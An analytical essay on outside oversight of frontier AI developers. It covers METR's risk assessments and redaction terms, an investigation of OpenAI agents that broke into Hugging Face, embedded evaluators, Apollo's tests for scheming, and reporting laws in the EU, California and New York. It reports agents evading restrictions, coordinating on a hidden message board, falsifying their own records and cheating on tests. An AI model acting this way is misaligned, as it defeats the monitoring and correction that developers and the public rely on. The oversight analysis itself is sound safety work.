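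### The Frontier Risk Report and silent exit

In a single assessment from 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and told it how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have kept it running if the company had made a determined effort to shut it down.

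METR assessed whole companies instead of single models so that it could repeat the exercise periodically, not only at releases. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the deeper access let METR set an upper bound on the risk without the caveats earlier projects had needed. Some of the evidence still came from the companies' own statements, for instance that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable.

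METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve it. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments, for accuracy or to add information.

The companies could also avoid an unwelcome report by leaving the project. A company could leave for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not announce that it had taken part. Readers would therefore not know if a fifth company had joined and then left.

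Silent exit can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose six companies join, two of them have a serious problem, and one of those two leaves after seeing its private report. Readers would then put the rate of serious problems at one in five instead of one in three. The possibility of leaving also gives a company more leverage in a dispute over redactions, because METR would lose the company's whole contribution if it left.

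There is still a decent case for the offer, because METR was asking competitors to show their internal models to the same outsider in a process nobody had tried before. At least one of them might have refused if leaving would have embarrassed it publicly. A company may also leave for a mundane reason, such as a staff shortage, and readers would suspect a worse one. METR could address most of these concerns by publishing only how many companies started and how many finished.

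The redaction terms were also loose. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mention those redactions.

METR is unusually frank that it accepted such terms because it depends on good relationships with the companies. It writes that this dependence affected both the design of the project and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. A careful evaluator should often leave out a claim it can't defend, whether or not it has a relationship to protect, but outsiders can't check how METR decided what to leave out.

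METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Its *Progress Report* describes their systems for monitoring agents as varying in quality. METR's approach gives little help to a customer or official who wants to know which companies had poor ones.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, eight days after announcing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed with METR on terms for an investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which also published the report.

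The agreement limited them to seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations a day earlier, including what the agents had done, whether they had tried to conceal it, and how they had reasoned. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behavior. The agreement left out three topics from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior.

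OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards of May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The company's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs were also out of scope. The investigators talked with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but about the agents and the data. The most detailed outside account of the breach therefore can't explain why earlier warnings did not reach OpenAI's leaders, and the public still depends on OpenAI for that explanation.

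A narrow scope made sense at first because the investigators expected to have only two days and OpenAI's staff were busy with their own investigation. The questions were still the same in mid-August, although a narrow scope made less sense after OpenAI had publicly described the May message boards and invited the investigators back twice.

OpenAI was much more flexible about data. At the start of the first visit, it supplied about 80 transcripts it had selected. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 others, along with the full contents of the main message board, which arrived late on the last day. They wrote in their draft that they could not reach confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was.

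OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In their next draft, they warned that they might be missing important events because most of the attack seemed to lie outside the transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated their check on a larger sample, found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and offered a third visit. For that visit, it used a simple search to find every agent that had used the message board. The final set of about 1,300 transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

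The investigators' right to describe the gaps in their data probably helped them get more of it. OpenAI could either publish alongside a report that called its own evidence incomplete or supply more evidence, and it deserves credit for supplying more. A company that also controlled how the report described its limitations would have had less reason to do so.

During the third visit, the investigators discovered that agents had falsified small parts of their own records in at least 96 of 1,300 transcripts. They had more data than before, and the extra days also gave them time to ask a better question. They had 285 transcripts during the second visit, and a random sample of that size from the 1,300 would have contained about 21 of the altered ones. They may well have had several at that point without noticing, since an earlier search for deception had missed this behavior.

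The investigators could also request data from OpenAI's systems but not retrieve it themselves. They couldn't query the research model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Deactivating the model was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing an explanation by recreating a situation and watching what the model did.

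The investigators also had far too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. Sol was one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators caught it making errors and being too charitable to the agents it described, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. A model from another company would have been more independent, if OpenAI had been willing to share its transcripts outside the company.

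OpenAI and the investigators then exchanged drafts for more than three weeks. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The private report contained more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They also corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. By contrast, METR reported in 2025 that Anthropic's review led to no change of tone.

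A change of tone can matter because readers may learn that a hazard exists but not how serious it is, as NASA's managers did with the O-rings. The changes may equally have removed exaggeration, and the published report is still quite critical, but readers can't compare the drafts to check.

The investigators say they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and that this influenced their judgment as they drafted the report and negotiated redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI saw every draft of their report, but they did not see OpenAI's own report until it was published, on the same day as theirs.

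### What a redaction statement can tell a reader

Each recent METR assessment has a redaction summary statement near the top. In the statement for the report on the breach, METR writes that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

The investigators first tried to agree with OpenAI on wording that described each important redaction where it occurred. For example, the text includes a note that OpenAI removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The statement at the top covers whatever the two sides could not agree to describe. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the text mention it, the investigators could have said at the top that important information was missing.

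It is useful for an evaluator who has seen the removed material to tell readers whether the conclusions depend on it. A company also has less to gain from deleting an inconvenient fact if the evaluator is allowed to say that something important was removed.

But the statement covers only redactions that mattered to the conclusions. It doesn't cover the number of smaller redactions, documents the evaluator never received, or claims the evaluator dropped to avoid conflict. What it covers also depends on the investigation's scope. If an employee had told the investigators that a manager ignored a warning in May, and OpenAI had removed the remark, the statement could have stayed the same, because the investigators drew no conclusions about May.

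In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times.

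Anthropic explained that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is serious for both safety and commercial reasons, since a description of how one company speeds up its research could help others do the same. But withholding the evidence also has a serious drawback, because other experts who might have interpreted it differently can't see it. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

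As a compromise, Anthropic could show the hidden evidence to a few more people, such as a second evaluator or a government institute, under the same confidentiality rules. Its secrets would be slightly less safe, but the public would no longer depend on one organization's reading of ambiguous material.

METR disagreed in public despite heavy redaction. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but wrote that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

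### Evaluators compared with NASA's overseers

Vaughan's two conditions, autonomy and interdependence, fit these engagements well. METR can see internal models and records only with the developers' consent, and the developers want a credible outsider's opinion of their safety claims. A commenter on the Frontier Risk Report said that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. That seems right, because a developer can find another evaluator or do without one, while METR can't study the most advanced internal models without the few companies that have them.

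METR's admissions in May and August show that this dependence affected some of its decisions. It is harder to tell whether it has affected METR's conclusions. Anthropic gave METR its deepest access in August 2026, three months after METR had called one of the company's reports inadequate, so criticism evidently didn't end the relationship. But in each of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR agreed with the company that the risk was low, which may simply have been true. Nobody will know how much disagreement these arrangements can survive until an evaluator tells a company that a model is too dangerous to keep running.

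The parallel with NASA fails in several ways, some of which favor the evaluators. Unlike NASA's internal safety staff, METR takes no money from the organizations it checks and can run its own tests. It works with several companies, so it could survive losing one. It also publishes an account of its dependence on them, so readers can discount its findings accordingly. A sociologist needed years of archival work to describe the equivalent dependence at NASA.

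The terms are also more deliberate than most of what Vaughan described. Lawyers and managers wrote down who could redact what, and the evaluators signed. Redaction keeps the details of a hazard from customers, governments and rival developers who may face the same problem. It does little to keep the hazard from the developer's own staff, since some of them must read the private version to redact it. Vaughan's term applies to the outsiders as long as their ignorance of a hazard is only a side effect.

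In one respect the evaluators are worse off than NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. Congress created the panel by law, and NASA could not have dismissed it for asking unwelcome questions. METR was at OpenAI in August at the company's invitation. Without that invitation, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what its agents had done and whatever Hugging Face could work out from its own side.

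## Evaluators placed inside AI companies

METR investigated OpenAI's agents after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Many evaluators now want to be placed inside a developer before anything goes wrong, while the company is training a model and its staff are using it.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers start hosting embedded evaluators now and let them work continuously. In September 2026 Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host them, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

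### What tests of a finished model miss

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. This seems right, since the agents broke in during OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led them, so no evaluator would have received a final version. METR did test the other model known to have taken part, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that it cheated. But an outside test of one model could not have revealed that agents in OpenAI's training runs were leaving each other notes.

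Apollo Research also gives more general reasons. A model can do harm during internal deployment, long before any final test. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. An evaluator inside the company can examine both internal deployment and these procedures. Apollo's other reason, evaluation awareness, is harder to overcome, but an embedded evaluator can at least read records of the model's real work for employees, outside any test.

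### Whose access counts as an employee's

An evaluator with "employee-equivalent access" could see very little at a company with strict need-to-know rules. OpenAI's information tenting once kept even senior staff out of some projects.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to give evaluators the same access as their "highly privileged employees". Except for customers' sensitive data, evaluators would get the same systems, data, tools and rooms as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments. They could also talk to relevant employees alone. Charnock and colleagues would also require developers to grant any further request unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and to tell the evaluator that reason.

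The letter also says that, to be independent, evaluators should control what their reports conclude, speak directly to the company's board, and be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding if their findings are unflattering. Companies should host several evaluation organizations and let them publish their disagreements. Companies could redact a report only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. Intellectual property is a broad category, though, and would probably cover most of what Anthropic removed from METR's October assessment.

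Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo wants developers to make specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove in public reports. This forces a company to say something that could turn out to be false. But claims also steer evaluators toward hazards that somebody has already imagined. For example, nobody at OpenAI would have thought to claim in May that its agents had no message board.

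### Four claims about scheming

Apollo has worked out such claims for scheming. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) concentrates on one form of it, a model's attempts to subvert the methods for aligning and controlling itself or its successors. To continue safely, a developer should be able to claim that:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
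2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency toward it.
3. The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment.
4. Somebody would detect any reasoning about subversion.

The claim about internal deployment is weak evidence without the claim about detection, because the record also looks clean when monitors miss something. If a model makes three attempts and monitors catch each one half the time, there is a one in eight chance that the record will show nothing. If they catch each attempt 90% of the time, the chance falls to one in a thousand.

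At OpenAI, the claim about incentives would have been false or nearly false, since some training runs had rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions. An evaluator checking it in May would have been investigating roughly the right area.

### Training-run assessments

In July, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) had already separately proposed that developers let outsiders review the later stages of training before a release.

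Apollo reasons that a scheming model escapes detection only if it both chooses well when to scheme and has reasoning that people can't understand well enough to predict its behavior in other situations. A half-trained model might fail to meet one of these conditions, for example by writing down a plan that it would learn to leave out with further training. Apollo is very uncertain how often this would happen, and says that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge outside an experiment.

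A full assessment would go through three kinds of records:

1. **Checkpoints.** The reviewer tests versions of the model saved during training and reads their raw chains of thought, looking for signs such as power-seeking or good behavior that the model adopts only to get through training. The developer can run a fixed set of tests for the reviewer, or give the reviewer direct access to the checkpoints. Direct access is more useful because the reviewer can follow up on a strange answer.
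2. **Training data.** The reviewer reads the examples the model learned from, the tasks it practised, the rules for scoring them, and transcripts of its attempts. These show whether training really rewarded the bad behavior. They also help to show whether the cause was a single faulty dataset, which is fairly easy to fix, or a pressure spread across hundreds of tasks. Apollo worries that a developer's own staff will be too ready to settle on the easy explanation.
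3. **Decisions.** The reviewer reads a log of what staff noticed during training and what they changed in response. If staff see alarming reasoning and add examples of nicer-looking reasoning, that may be sensible once. If they do it many times, the effect is hard to distinguish from training the model to hide its thoughts. Apollo admits that nobody knows how much of this is too much.

The log would be a good remedy for structural secrecy, because someone outside the training team would regularly read what the team had noticed. But Apollo's version records only interventions and their causes. If the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May changed nothing, its log might have had no entry about the board. Developers should also record odd behavior that staff noticed but decided not to act on.

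The evidence would stay private, and the reviewer would publish only a conclusion, for example that no checkpoint had gamed its training to pursue a seriously harmful goal.

Apollo suggests protecting different secrets in different ways. Training data are mostly valuable in bulk, so reviewers could work on the developer's machines to limit how much data could leave. A training method may fit into a few sentences, which a reviewer could remember despite any technical control, so the developer would have to rely on a nondisclosure agreement. Early trials could expose less if the developer shared an old training run, or only the data it used between two neighboring checkpoints that behave very differently. The developer could also run the reviewer's searches itself and return the scores, although the reviewer would need to see some raw data to improve the searches.

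Old training runs are good practice for evaluators, but assessing them comes too late to prevent anything that went wrong. Evaluators could assess current runs during training, so the assessments would not have to delay a release.

### Placements so far

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer's internal systems. The employee had access to part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outsider testing a model remotely would probably have missed it.

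METR's account of the placement does not mention testing what happened after a monitor raised an alarm. Anthropic has said that it had not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring. OpenAI's June alert failed at about this stage, after a tool had worked and people had looked at the result. Future placements should therefore follow some alerts through to a decision.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic again for the October assessment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They are METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

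| Evaluator | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, to assess the four claims about scheming |
| METR | An assessment of misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with a second assessment planned for its monitors |
| Transluce | A team on site for six weeks from early December, to review OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Researchers who analyze models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's staff make them safer |

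Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work is an essential part of the pilot. OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. That rule prevents Apollo from spreading office rumors but gives OpenAI control over knowledge that nobody has written down. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report that it refused.

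Transluce's access includes raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and at least one model that only OpenAI employees use. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

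Apollo is also dissatisfied. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised, and the evaluators' descriptions support him. Still, a company may reasonably start small with something so new, and OpenAI has told Transluce that it intends to allow a broader assessment in early 2027.

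### Would an embedded evaluator have caught the May warnings?

A team working at OpenAI on these terms in May would probably not have been given access to the relevant project, because so few people used the research model. A team limited to one training run would have seen the agents' notes only if OpenAI had chosen that run.

Employee-equivalent access would have removed the formal barrier but might not have been enough. The leaders who handled the July alarm could presumably have asked for any record they wanted, but they did not know about the message board, so they did not know to ask about it. An evaluator would have had to read training transcripts routinely, without waiting for somebody to point out a problem.

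An evaluator who had seen the notes would have had some advantages over OpenAI's staff. The staff had a model to finish, while the evaluator's whole job would have been to look for agents that got around their controls. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing. But a note asking for a missing file does not look much like subversion, and an evaluator might have dismissed it as a quirk. The cases of forbidden internet access should have been more alarming. Even in August, investigators who knew about the attack at first overlooked records that agents had falsified.

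A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests that wider access would help more than better detection. Suppose a hazard is in one of five projects, and the company lets the evaluator into one of them without knowing where the hazard is. If an evaluator in the right project has a 60% chance of recognizing the hazard, and the company then has a 70% chance of acting in time, the chance of preventing harm is about 8% (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7). Perfect recognition would raise it to 14%. Access to all five projects would raise it to 42%, or somewhat less if the evaluator had to spread the same hours over more work.

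OpenAI had about six weeks between the late-May observations and the breach. A quarterly report could easily have come too late, so an evaluator would have needed a way to report concerns quickly. Transluce can take concerns directly to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. In June, such a route would have bypassed the point where the responders' information stopped. Executives might still have refused to slow down, as they did when two employees emailed them, but an evaluator with the right to publish is harder to ignore.

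### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Federal regulations entitle them to "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees. This is the kind of access that AI evaluators are asking for. The inspectors also have much more authority behind them than AI evaluators do, because the NRC can order a plant to shut down.

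Resident inspectors can still miss a serious hazard. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining was holding in the coolant. The US Congress's audit office reported in 2004 that resident inspectors had known of acid deposits on the lid and of air filters clogged with the same material. They did not realize what these signs could mean, so they did not fully describe them to colleagues at the NRC, some of whom might have understood.

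This is uncomfortably similar to what happened at OpenAI. The inspectors had the right access and were at the right plant, but their knowledge did not reach the people who could interpret it. An embedded AI evaluator would therefore need regular contact with a wider group of specialists, which strict confidentiality makes harder. One accident does not show that the inspectors were useless, since nobody counts the accidents they have prevented.

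### Bank examiners and capture

Evidence from banking is more encouraging about supervision in general. In a 2020 paper, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared American banks that received more of their supervisors' time with similar banks that received less. They found that the closely supervised banks held less risky loans and had less volatile results, without growing more slowly or earning less. However, they measured how much attention supervisors gave a bank, not whether the examiners worked inside it.

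Examiners who work inside a bank risk coming to see things as the bank does. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervision had failed. His 2009 report described a culture too deferential to banks. One person he interviewed reported seeing the "capture" of colleagues within three weeks on the job.

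AI evaluators are probably more exposed to capture than bank examiners, because a developer can decline to invite them back. Today's placements are voluntary, though one draft bill in Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Money can add to the pressure. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI supplies the computing and approves which Transluce staff may come. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire is said to have turned the offer down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's placement looks like contract work. Such work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders weak evidence. Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also pursues a social purpose, so its readers should also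 know which developers are its customers.

Developers could reduce the danger by hosting several evaluators at once, as the AI Evaluator Forum's letter recommends, because a captured team's report would stand out from the others. Evaluation organizations could also rotate their staff between companies. American law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised, and Charnock and colleagues suggest similar waiting periods before evaluators join a developer's competitors. Waiting periods should also apply to jobs at the host, since an evaluator who hopes to work there has a reason to be lenient.

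### Security, cost and scarce experts

An evaluator in a developer's offices may overhear conversations or see projects unrelated to the assessment. Despite this risk, working on site can be safer than remote access, which exposes login details and sensitive data to the internet. The developer can supply the computers, record what evaluators do on them and check whatever they take away.

But some precautions would defeat the purpose of placing evaluators inside a company. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers physically separate evaluators from unrelated operations, and they treat it as a security risk that employees may tell evaluators about concerns they have not raised with management. Those conversations may be the best reason to have evaluators in the building if the goal is to catch hidden hazards. Emilio Segrè noticed the danger at Oak Ridge because he walked through the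 plant and asked the workers a question. Developers should keep evaluators away from secrets they plainly don't need, but an escort who sits in on every interview would make employees much less candid.

A developer may also worry about its reputation and lawsuits. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a breach of its systems, and a court could demand an evaluator's notes too. While placements are voluntary, only companies that accept evaluators take this risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance how to handle legal demands, but they think developers will mostly have to accept the risk. That seems fair, because an assessment that could never embarrass the company would not reassure outsiders.

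Hosting evaluators mainly takes up the developer's staff time, a small burden compared with the damage from a serious failure. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The shortage of qualified people is a bigger obstacle. If six developers each hosted three organizations, and each organization sent a team as large as Apollo's, the placements would need 108 people full-time. Few outsiders know how frontier models are trained, and the rest can't easily learn without access that developers hesitate to give to inexperienced people. Apollo Research proposes building up access and experience gradually, starting with tests that developers run for the evaluators. Former employees of AI companies could also fill some places, provided they did not review their own past work or a company in which they still held shares.

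### Secrets that evaluators must keep

Placing evaluators inside a company can shift secrecy from the company to the evaluators' own organization. Apollo Research and METR both aim to limit sensitive information to as few of their staff as practical, so evaluators placed at one company may be unable to discuss what they learn with colleagues placed at another.

Still, a secret shared with a good evaluator is safer than one that stays within a single team. The evaluator may understand it better and can take it to the company's leaders or board. Transluce will give the Safety and Security Committee its complete, unredacted findings. Embedding evaluators can therefore greatly reduce structural secrecy inside a company, even when the public learns very little.

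Outsiders in danger would benefit less. OpenAI's agreement prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that only employees use, including the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce had found the message board in May on the same terms, it could have warned the committee but could not have published its findings. Hugging Face's safety would have depended on what OpenAI did next. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take particularly serious concerns to a government body when the company's own oversight has failed to resolve them. The original placement agreement should include that right, because a company will be least willing to grant it after an evaluator has found something alarming.

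## What laws and governments require

An employee or evaluator who takes a concern outside the company needs a government body that will receive it, and a developer that discovers a fault needs to know whether it must report the fault. The European Union, California and New York have written rules about such reporting. The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements backed by the threat of stronger action, and Britain on voluntary agreements alone.

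### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act binds companies that supply AI models in the EU. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. The Code's chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) applies only to the most advanced models.

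Under that chapter, independent outside evaluators must test a model before its release. This requirement remained despite earlier talk of removing it, according to *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Evaluators should get whatever access is appropriate to the risk. That can include the model's activations, gradients and chains of thought, the version with the fewest safeguards, and information about its training data and earlier test results. The weakness is that the developer is the first to judge what access is appropriate.

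The Code's 20 business days for testing are likewise only an example, so a company that allows eight has not automatically broken the Code. But the company would have to explain to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, why eight days were enough.

*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, describes two cases in which a developer can skip outside evaluation. The first is when its model is "similarly safe" to another that has already complied, which depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. This is reasonable for a small update, but two models with the same scores can behave very differently when nobody is testing them. The second is when the developer looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. It must search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the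 risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so developers could use this exception often and in good faith.

Some of the Code's terms are better for evaluators than the contracts they have signed with American companies. Developers may not store or analyze an evaluator's test prompts without permission. For models already on the market, they must give some independent evaluators free access. They may not delay the release of those evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when releasing a finding would increase the danger. OpenAI's published contract terms set no limit on such delays.

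The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. They run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

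The AI Office receives the company's full risk report on each model. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. Before then, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it could not demand information, require access to a model or order a recall. It can now also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A larger gap remains because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, so a model that only employees ever use may never come under the rules.

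### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

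Most of the law depends on what counts as an incident, and summaries of it differ. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) mentions loss of control that causes death or injury and the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* adds a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. The statute covers such evasion only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk by doing so. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

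Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* gives the interval between summaries as three months, though the law lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule. This is one of the few legal duties anywhere that covers models the public can't use. But a summary can include only what the assessors knew.

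Developers may redact the safety documents that the law requires them to publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is better than allowing unexplained redactions, because an investigator can later check whether the stated reason was honest.

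The public can't use California's open-records law to get the incident reports or the internal-use summaries. The state may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027, the emergency office must also publish anonymized yearly summaries of them. Confidentiality should make companies more willing to report, but another company with the same problem could wait a year for a summary that doesn't identify the model.

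The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The smallest company in the "large" category, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in that much in about 18 hours, so damage to its reputation is probably the stronger deterrent.

### Who may blow the whistle

SB 53 has the most specific protection for employees of AI developers. A developer may not punish covered employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53 itself. It also may not use contracts to prevent these reports, so a clause like the one OpenAI dropped from its departure papers could not lawfully stop a covered employee from making one.

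Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must tell the employee every month what they are doing about the concern, and share the reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter. These rules directly address the problem of warnings that don't reach senior leadership. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives could also have gone to the attorney general, if their concerns met the legal standard.

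Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are "covered." A safety researcher clearly qualifies. An engineer who notices odd files during a training run may not, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking but not reports of dangers that break no law. Embedded evaluators are not the developer's employees, so they need protection in their agreements, as the AI Evaluator Forum's letter proposed.

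The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. The directive protects contractors and their staff as well as employees, but to be protected, someone who reports a dangerous model must still connect the danger to a breach of the act.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that the amendments brought the law much closer to California's SB 53. Its rules on redaction and internal-use summaries largely follow California's. The required contents of an incident report, quoted by IRMI, are almost the same in both states: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description,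 and whether the incident involved internal use.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. But New York's period begins when a developer has determined that an incident occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). California's begins at discovery. If a team sees something alarming but six weeks pass before anyone with authority determines that it was an incident, New York's deadline could fall a month after California's.

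MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final act left out the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. Losing the audits matters more than losing the whistleblower protections, because New York's general labor law still protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Without the audits, the state will learn about a model mainly from its developer.

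The office that administers the act can accept federal rules in place of its own incident reporting. This would spare companies from filing two reports, but it would not be worthwhile if the federal rules were vague or secret.

### Federal access before release

The main federal measure is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. It also directed them to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and to design a voluntary framework for developers of such models.

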